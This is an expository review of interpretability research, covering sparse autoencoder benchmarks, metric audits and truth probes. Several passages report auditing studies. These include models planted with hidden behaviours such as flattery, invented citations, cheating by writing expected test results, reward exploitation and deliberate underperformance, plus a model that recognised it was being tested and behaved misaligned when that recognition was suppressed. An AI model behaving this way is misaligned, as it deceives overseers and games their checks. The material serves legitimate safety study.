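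They give reasons for expecting sparse autoencoders to do worse on tasks with known concepts. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which puts any detector built on it at a disadvantage. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. Unreliable latents also do more harm in these tasks than in discovery, because a detector gets worse if it misses some of the texts about protests. In discovery, a latent with the same gaps can still suggest that protests matter. The researcher can then label the texts for protests directly and check whether the concept predicts clicks, without using the latent again.

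A table in the paper sorts the evidence by this rule. Under known concepts, it lists the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues and the detection and steering tests in *AxBench*. Under unknown concepts, it lists two successes: a method for generating hypotheses from collections of texts, and work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic on how a language model does addition and plans rhymes.

The table describes the tasks correctly, but its evidence for discovery is much weaker. Both negative studies are large comparisons with baselines. Of the successes, only the work on hypothesis generation is described as beating rival methods, and the same five researchers wrote that paper and the one containing the table. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed their findings by intervening in the model, which is good evidence that the findings are true but doesn't show that other tools would have missed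 them. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, they also used a method closely related to sparse autoencoders, rather than sparse autoencoders themselves.

The table also omits a comparison that ended in a tie. Kantamneni and colleagues had used latents to look for unknown flaws in their datasets as well as to detect known concepts. In a collection of texts by people and by AI, they found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. At first they thought only sparse autoencoders could reveal this, but their supervisor suggested checking which tokens from a large text corpus lay furthest along an ordinary probe's direction, and that worked too. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the latents were still considerably easier to use, partly because good software for browsing them already existed.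 The post adds that the probe method might miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important difference between the classes.

Peng and colleagues had already seen the negative results when they distinguished discovering unknown concepts from acting on known ones. Their paper first appeared in June 2025, some months after the negative studies, and its stated purpose is to reconcile those studies with continuing interest in the method. The first version took a stronger position under the title "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", which is how *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites it. The conference version dropped the second half of the title and mentions growing evidence that sparse autoencoders can be useful for known concepts too.

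However, the interest in discovery was older than the line. The paper on hypothesis generation came out in February 2025, the same month as the probing study. In the exchange with Marks, the DeepMind researcher listed finding "unknown unknowns" among the initial hopes for sparse autoencoders, along with representing concepts crisply and, ideally, decomposing activations completely. So discovery was not an excuse invented to save the method. But it was the least ambitious of those hopes, and a defender who now relies on it alone has given up the other two.

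Marks would divide the tasks differently. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolates it. In one such case, Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies but also relied on their gender. They removed the latents related to gender without using labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Gender was a known concept, so someone following Peng and colleagues' rule would not have tried this. Marks has since become less confident that the technique will work on harder problems, because deleting gendered words turned out to work well on this one.

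### Keeping the metric and changing the latents

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) answered the steering result by arguing that *AxBench* had steered with badly chosen latents. They did not dispute the task or the metric. Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires, but a latent that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept.

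To measure the difference, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent most promotes. They find these by passing the latent's direction through the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token predictions. The *input score* measures how well this list matches what the latent responds to. They collect texts on which the latent fires strongly, take from each text the token on which it fires most, and compute the share of these tokens that are on the list.

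The *output score* measures what happens when they turn the latent up. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and look at whichever token from the list the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the model's vocabulary contains *V* tokens, they compute

(1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*.

The output score is the increase in this quantity when the latent is turned up. Computing it requires a single run of the model and no labelled examples.

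One latent in an early layer fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified it, the model began repeating "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few latents score highly on both measures. High input scores are common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

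Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering scores again run from 0 to 2, and those for the other methods are the ones *AxBench* reported for this model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
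| SAE, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, no selection, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Compared with the published figures, the score rose nearly threefold at layer 20 and slightly more than threefold at layer 31. But selection by output score doesn't explain all of this rise. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without selection, they got higher scores than *AxBench* did, perhaps because they drew a different sample of instructions or because the language model that judges the answers is inconsistent. Compared with that rerun, selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

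The averages also cover different sets of concepts. Each concept in the test comes with one latent, so discarding a latent discards its concept. The selected score averages only the concepts for which the dictionary had a good steering latent, whereas the other methods had to handle every concept. The table therefore overstates how well sparse autoencoders would do on an arbitrary concept. This matters less in practice, since a practitioner could compute the output score first and use another method wherever it is low. Even compared with the selected score, prompting is about twice as good.

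Even with these caveats, the reply has an advantage over a change of metric. Arad and colleagues predicted that better latents would raise a score critics had already accepted, and that prediction could have failed. A critic can dispute the size of the improvement but can't complain that they chose a more favorable test. Their result also changes the lesson of *AxBench*, because some of the dictionary's apparent failure came from how people searched it.

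Later work suggests the search is still far from optimal. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with sets of 100 to 1,500 latents and found that some partly random sets did better than the top-ranked ones. A sparse autoencoder often splits one concept between several similar latents, some of which rank low, and adding these neighbours helped. In making Llama 2 less toxic, their best sparse autoencoder method succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 71% for steering along a linear probe's direction and 68% for the difference in means. Sparse autoencoders beat these two baselines in most comparisons but not all, and Liu and colleagues did not compare them with prompting, which had come first in *AxBench*.

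### Can anyone score discovery?

A rule drawn up after the results can still predict new ones. If Peng and colleagues are right, sparse autoencoders should beat other tools when nobody has named the concept beforehand. To check this, researchers need a way to score discoveries other than accuracy at finding a given concept.

Hypothesis generation is one downstream task that uses sparse autoencoders. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the procedure. A sparse autoencoder converts each text's embedding (a vector that represents the whole text) into a list of latent values. A statistical model picks the few latents that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. A language model then compares texts where a chosen latent is strongly active with texts where it is inactive, and describes the difference.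 That description gives researchers a hypothesis they can test with ordinary statistics, for example that headlines about protests attract more clicks.

Peng and colleagues report that their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model for hypotheses, counting phrases, sorting the texts by topic, and selecting entries of the embeddings directly. They also report that human raters found their method's hypotheses more helpful. This is a real improvement over baselines on a discovery task, and it shows that discovery is no vaguer than detection once someone has stated the concept in words. However, the count of significant hypotheses does not measure how many every method missed.

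Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods on the similar task of finding unexpected differences between two language models from their answers to the same prompts. One was adapted from the sparse autoencoder method of *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Peng and colleagues cite as a practical success for discovery. The other used only language models. One model listed the differences between each pair of answers, the pipeline grouped similar differences, and a model summarised each group. Both methods used answers to 1,000 real user prompts and produced hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model B".

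Kempf and colleagues had to decide what makes such a hypothesis good. Earlier work had scored it by how much more often a judge model saw the behaviour in one model's answers than in the other's. They split this score into two measures, using 500 new prompts. *Frequency*, *f*, is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears more strongly in one of the answers. *Accuracy*, *a*, is the share of those prompts on which that answer comes from the predicted model. The old score equals *f*(2*a* − 1), so it can be the same for very different hypotheses. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the predicted model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. The researchers also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

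The two methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. Both detected that a model the researchers had trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the language-model method detected that the model's answers were also far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Both methods found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, but the sparse autoencoder method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. Kempf and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders for such low-level details and language models for broader patterns.

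Neither method revealed that another model had learned to assume its user was female, an assumption that rarely showed in the model's answers. Kempf and colleagues knew the methods had missed this only because they had chosen a model with a known peculiarity. When two ordinary models are compared, their metrics can be used to score the differences a method reports, but not to count the ones it misses.

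### Looking for planted behaviours

In auditing experiments, researchers deal with that problem by training a model to have a hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know what it is then look for it with various tools. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had been trained to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. Sparse autoencoders were useful for this, but Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. He took this mainly as a sign that the task needed interpretability less than he had thought.

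Human auditors are scarce, and once they know the answer they can't audit the same model again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

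Chatting alone found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools didn't look inside the model. One used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any of the four kinds of model.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because latents about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

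This was a discovery task by Peng and colleagues' definition, since the agent did not know which behaviour to look for, so the result counts against the rule. A defender can argue that the test understated the method's value. The sparse autoencoder tool showed latents only from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and a model that behaves oddly only with Anthropic researchers may show no sign of it on those prompts. The agent also failed to follow up useful evidence about a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. But the gap also affected other kinds of tools, and the team had already refined the sparse autoencoder tool on 12 of the models to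 make its output less noisy.

Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time. A stronger agent might make better use of the latents, but it might also ask better questions. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so those results can't show which tool is best. Questioning is also not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing experiment in which people without access to a model's internals failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

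Sparse autoencoders do better on tasks involving unknown concepts than on tasks involving known ones, where they consistently lose to simple baselines. With unknown concepts, they have one clear win, in hypothesis generation, and a draw in comparing models. On another benchmark they occasionally help, but other tools help more. These results are a reason to keep using sparse autoencoders for exploration, but they don't show that sparse autoencoders are especially good at it.

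### DeepMind's case for leaving the method open

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a broader conclusion in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should first state a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, and then choose a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. They can use any method, but should start with simple tools such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

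The team uses its own work on sparse autoencoders as a warning. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody could tell from a somewhat lower error what the autoencoders could do. The team says it learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change of direction, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering, although researchers had hoped for years that they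 would find cleaner directions.

On this view, a task can be a fair test even if there is no reason to expect sparse autoencoders to excel at it. If detecting harmful intent matters, the best detector is the one to use. That is a sensible way to decide which tool to use or fund, but it helps less in judging whether latents match a model's concepts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies that proxy tasks can also be about understanding, such as extracting a planted goal or testing any prediction that follows from a claim about how a model works.

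The post also warns against trusting a proxy task too much. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. But in exploratory projects, the post allows researchers to choose a task afterwards to fit what they have found. This is useful when nobody knows in advance what they will find, but it also lets a defender look for whichever task makes the method look good. The post does ask anyone who presents a new method to compare it with baselines, and it treats failure to find any suitable task as a bad sign.

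Some researchers think even this requires results too soon. One critic commented that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The post grants that undirected curiosity may produce the most important discoveries, and reports that the team disagrees about how much of it to support. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, prefers to explore freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check.

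## Can the metrics tell a good sparse autoencoder from a bad one?

Both sides of this dispute rely on metrics, which researchers began testing in 2026. They built sparse autoencoders that ought to do badly and checked whether the metrics rated them badly. They also scored the same sparse autoencoder several times to see how much the score changed.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Training normally adjusts both the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and the decoder, which holds the latents' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three null baselines by restricting one or the other:

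- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, so training adjusts only the encoder.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions that can move a little. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).
- A *frozen encoder* has random, fixed weights, so chance largely determines which texts make a latent fire. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

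If the usual metrics show whether a sparse autoencoder has learned a model's concepts, a fully trained one should beat all three easily. Korznikov and colleagues compared them on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, using explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, a language model reads texts that make a latent fire and describes the latent. A second model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts make the latent fire. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. For sparse probing, they find the one latent that best separates, say, French texts from others, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts. For causal editing, they change latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing other facts about Paris. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

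| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained sparse autoencoders, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these are the best baseline scores on each metric, and no single baseline achieved all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen decoder. They also ran significance tests covering two designs, two language models and three layers, with three runs of each version. Fully trained sparse autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20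 of 30 on causal editing. "Match" is therefore too strong, though the gaps are still uncomfortably small.

### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because training can turn its latents partway toward real concepts. A latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start *r* can still point along 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *u* is any direction perpendicular to *r*. Training can choose *u* to lie almost exactly along a real concept, which gives the latent a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. This is about 30 times the typical similarity between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, which is about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary concept lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out close alignment but not this partial alignment.

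They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a concept. The causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Most of the performance therefore remains when training can hardly move the directions.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, and interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire. The baselines' good scores show that these metrics don't measure the decoder directions, but not that a dictionary that has learned nothing would score well. The frozen encoder is a better null baseline here, and it did worse. It scored 0.638 on probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

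Causal editing has a different weakness. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 because it preserves every other fact perfectly. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, one version of the frozen-decoder baseline failed in all three runs, with zero explained variance and probing at chance. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version, so the metric could hardly have separated good autoencoders from bad ones on that model.

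*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits six metrics in the SAEBench collection, is the closest thing to a published reply. Chanin made two damaged copies of a widely used sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. In one, the directions were shuffled among the latents. The other had all its weights random, with its threshold set so that about as many latents fired as in the original.

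| Metric | Original | Directions shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Probing, SAEBench's own datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The random copy scored well below the original on all six metrics, including two not shown here, so the metrics can distinguish a trained sparse autoencoder from an entirely random one. (Causal editing can score below 0.5 because an imprecise edit also disturbs the facts it should preserve.) But shuffling the directions made no difference to probing or interpretability, which confirms that those metrics don't test the decoder. And a score of 0.745 for random weights is high enough that, as Chanin warns, a casual user could mistake such a dictionary for a weak but meaningful one.

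In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and got latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives, so a latent can fire consistently on a particular word. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, interpretability researchers accepted the result but blamed part of it on the automatic scoring procedure. The paper is now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which makes it a criticism of the metrics.

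### Tests with known features

When researchers construct artificial activations, they know the true features and can check whether a sparse autoencoder recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues made activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions, which served as the features. They gave each sparse autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, Gao and colleagues' TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest values for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a similar design called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

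The 7–9% figure is less bad than it looks, because the recovered features were almost all among the most common. Under the firing rates that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that dictionaries, at least those too small to hold every feature, should learn the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in sparse autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents also appeared in all five larger ones. But Korznikov and colleagues' sparse autoencoders had room for every feature, so the theory doesn't explain why they missed the rarer ones. It also doesn't explain why BatchTopK found almost nothing when all features were equally common.

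Real features also depend on one another, which this test left out. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial model with 16,384 features, some of which can fire only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They recommend training sparse autoencoders with 4,096 latents on it, because those for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, whose training makes smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one work on their own, matched the true features best but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching pursuit sparse autoencoders pick latents one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones left over. They improved reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves. No design recovered everything, even though the artificial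 model was built to satisfy the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders.

### How large a difference is noise?

Researchers usually compare designs that differ only slightly, so a metric also has to give nearly the same score each time it is run on the same sparse autoencoder. Chanin scored one sparse autoencoder five times on each metric, changing only the random seed, which affects, for example, how the data are split. The standard deviation *s* of those scores determines how far apart two sparse autoencoders must score, when each is scored once, for the difference to be reliable.

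The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. Because Chanin estimated *s* from only five runs, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The gap therefore has to be at least

2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*.

For probing with one latent on SAEBench's own datasets, *s* was 0.009, so the minimum is about 0.035. In Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison, the fully trained version beat the frozen decoder by 0.029 on that test. A single run of each wouldn't have been enough to tell which was better, and even with three runs the difference was not significant. Their interpretability scores came from single runs on 200 latents. When Chanin also used 200 latents, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a gap of 0.03 in interpretability could be noise too.

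Probing was much steadier on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled for their negative study, with an *s* of 0.001 and a minimum difference of 0.004. SAEBench's original version uses only five datasets, so one odd dataset or unlucky split affects the result more. The larger version also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularize each probe, instead of one fixed setting. Chanin considers it the most reliable metric in the audit.

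Even so, it did not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder that differed in a single setting, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain. Four were basic training measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were causal editing and the 113-dataset probing scores with one and five latents. With 16 latents, a different variant scored highest on the same probing test for each of the three starting points.

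Reconstruction error ranked the four variants in the same order every time. It was the most repeatable metric, even though researchers had stopped trusting it. A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing, however. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a case in which reconstruction seemed to have converged, yet separate training runs produced directions whose similarity was within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

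### Two metrics that got worse with training

The two other metrics in the audit involve switching off latents. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a probe trained to recognise a profession from misleading data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. Researchers switch off the *N* latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* uses separate probes for several professions. Researchers find the *N* latents whose removal most damages one probe and measure how much less removing them damages the others.

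Chanin followed four sparse autoencoders through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With *N* set to 500, both scores fell as training went on. With *N* at its usual value of 10, the score for spurious correlation removal still fell for two of the four. The sparse autoencoders' reconstruction, probing and interpretability scores all improved over the same period, which suggests that they were not deteriorating.

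Both metrics gave the random copy a score of about zero, so they can detect complete failure. They are less reliable at ranking sparse autoencoders that work. Chanin tested this on 35 sparse autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench*, where the true quality is known, and calculated rank correlations (1 means the metric puts them in the right order, −1 in reverse order). For spurious correlation removal, the correlation with how well the latents' directions matched the true features was 0.65 when *N* was 10 but −0.64 when *N* was 500. For targeted probe perturbation at the usual setting, it was −0.03. Probing with 16 latents did better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 on concepts built at least partly from features the dictionary had room to learn.

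### How a perfect dictionary scored

The artificial model also allows a partial check on the claim that an ideal sparse autoencoder would fail practical tests. Chanin built a "perfect oracle" with the true directions of 4,096 features and their exact values on every input. On spurious correlation removal, a metric in regular use, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained sparse autoencoders. So a dictionary can represent every feature it covers perfectly and still score below worse ones.

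This helps Till's objection in principle, but not much in the case he was discussing. His complaint was about probing, which tracked true quality fairly well in Chanin's tests. Those tests compared sparse autoencoders with one another, whereas Till claimed that even an ideal one could lose to a linear probe on the raw activations. Chanin's tasks also used single features or combinations of two or three, so they don't cover concepts that depend on hundreds. A direct test of the objection could compare the oracle with a linear probe on concepts of increasing complexity.

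For a real language model, researchers can build a substitute for the oracle on a narrow task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* proposes making a dictionary from labelled examples of the concepts a task requires, then comparing sparse autoencoders' performance with that of the dictionary. When GPT-2 Small had to identify the indirect object of a sentence, newer sparse autoencoders were competitive with the supervised dictionary. This result comes from one small model and a task whose concepts researchers already understood.

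### Which latents count towards interpretability?

The usual interpretability score is an average over latents, so a latent that fires once in a million words counts as much as one that fires constantly. Smith and colleagues point out that a useless sparse autoencoder could therefore score well. Suppose 9,900 latents each respond to one particular pair of words and fire on one token in 100,000, while 100 unintelligible latents fire on every token and do all the reconstruction. If the clear latents score 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.99. Weighting each latent by how often it fires reduces the score to about 0.001, which more fairly reflects the latents someone would see firing on an ordinary sentence.

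The weighting changed what Smith and colleagues found in real sparse autoencoders. Simple averages showed no clear pattern, but weighted averages showed that nearly all designs became less interpretable as more latents fired at once. With weighting, the team's own modification, which discourages latents from firing too often, also tended to score better than the standard version of the same design. The example of the useless sparse autoencoder is a good reason for weighting whichever design scores better, and the team reported both averages, which should ease any suspicion that they chose a convenient metric. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether researchers should try to remove frequent latents, since some may represent something real that nobody yet understands.

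Even a good interpretability score may be weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder is useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each one's interpretability with its steering score on *AxBench*. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two sparse autoencoders was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

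Some of that weakness may come from measurement noise, since random errors in either score pull a correlation towards zero. In Chanin's audit, differences in interpretability between quite different sparse autoencoders were less than twice as large as the metric's fluctuations during training. Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering by about 52% over Arad and colleagues' selection method. Among these latents, the correlation with interpretability disappeared, which noise does not obviously explain. People who want to steer a model should therefore measure steering directly.

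### What this does to favourable and unfavourable results

When almost every sparse autoencoder does well on a metric, good scores lose more of their value as evidence than bad scores do. Suppose 95% of good sparse autoencoders pass a test, but so do 80% of bad ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a sparse autoencoder is good by only about 1.2, whereas a fail cuts them to a quarter. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines therefore weaken the claim that high interpretability or probing scores prove a sparse autoencoder has found a model's concepts, but they give much less reason to dismiss a bad score. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and recommend training the frozen baselines alongside any new design.

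Noise affects both sides more evenly, because it can make one design look better by luck or hide a real improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant gain in probing from more than a year of new designs, but they could have missed a small one. Noise can't explain every loss to a baseline, though. In Arad and colleagues' rerun of the *AxBench* steering test, sparse autoencoders scored higher even without better latents, but the published score for prompting was still far higher.

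Better dictionaries tend to score lower on spurious correlation removal when *N* is large. A defender therefore has good grounds for rejecting a bad score in that setting, but must reject good scores there for the same reason.

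## What does the accuracy of a truth probe show?

Truth probes look easier to judge than sparse autoencoders because researchers know whether a statement such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true and can count how many statements the probe classifies correctly. High accuracy on new statements shows that truth can be decoded from the model's activations, at least for statements of that kind. But the probe may have learned to compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, or it may detect some other property that the true statements happen to share. Even if the probe detects truth, its accuracy can't show whether the model uses that information.

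### Control tasks and selectivity

To find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared real tasks with artificial ones. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. No property of language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is

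accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising. The choice of metric also affects which ELMo layer looks better. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

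Low selectivity makes the probe's accuracy weak evidence that the information is present, but doesn't show that it is missing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas the best strategy in the control task is pure memorisation.

A bigger risk for truth probes than memorising words is probably that the true and false examples differ in some way other than truth, so a useful control has to target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do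 well by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable clue. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat their controls, with an average lead in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe, which becomes a problem once a model knows things that its labellers don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question, they write one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" text and the average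 "no" activation from every "no" text, which is meant to hide the answer word. A linear probe then converts the two activations into *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the probabilities that each text is true. Training minimises the average of

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second pushes one of them towards zero, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything.

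Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore looked like a way to detect a model's knowledge even when its output contradicts that knowledge. But the researchers noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format.

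A later post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested untrained probes with random weights. They averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. One reason is that the CCS loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so the experimenters score both versions and keep the better one. A random probe that gets 25% of the answers right therefore counts as 75% accurate. Random probes are a null baseline, so CCS should be compared with their accuracy rather than with 50%.

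One of the CCS researchers replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts the error rate to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. The researcher also took the random probes' success as a sign that truth is prominent in the activations, since many directions separate true from false. That interpretation is reasonable, but it makes accuracy less useful for identifying one direction as the model's own representation of truth.

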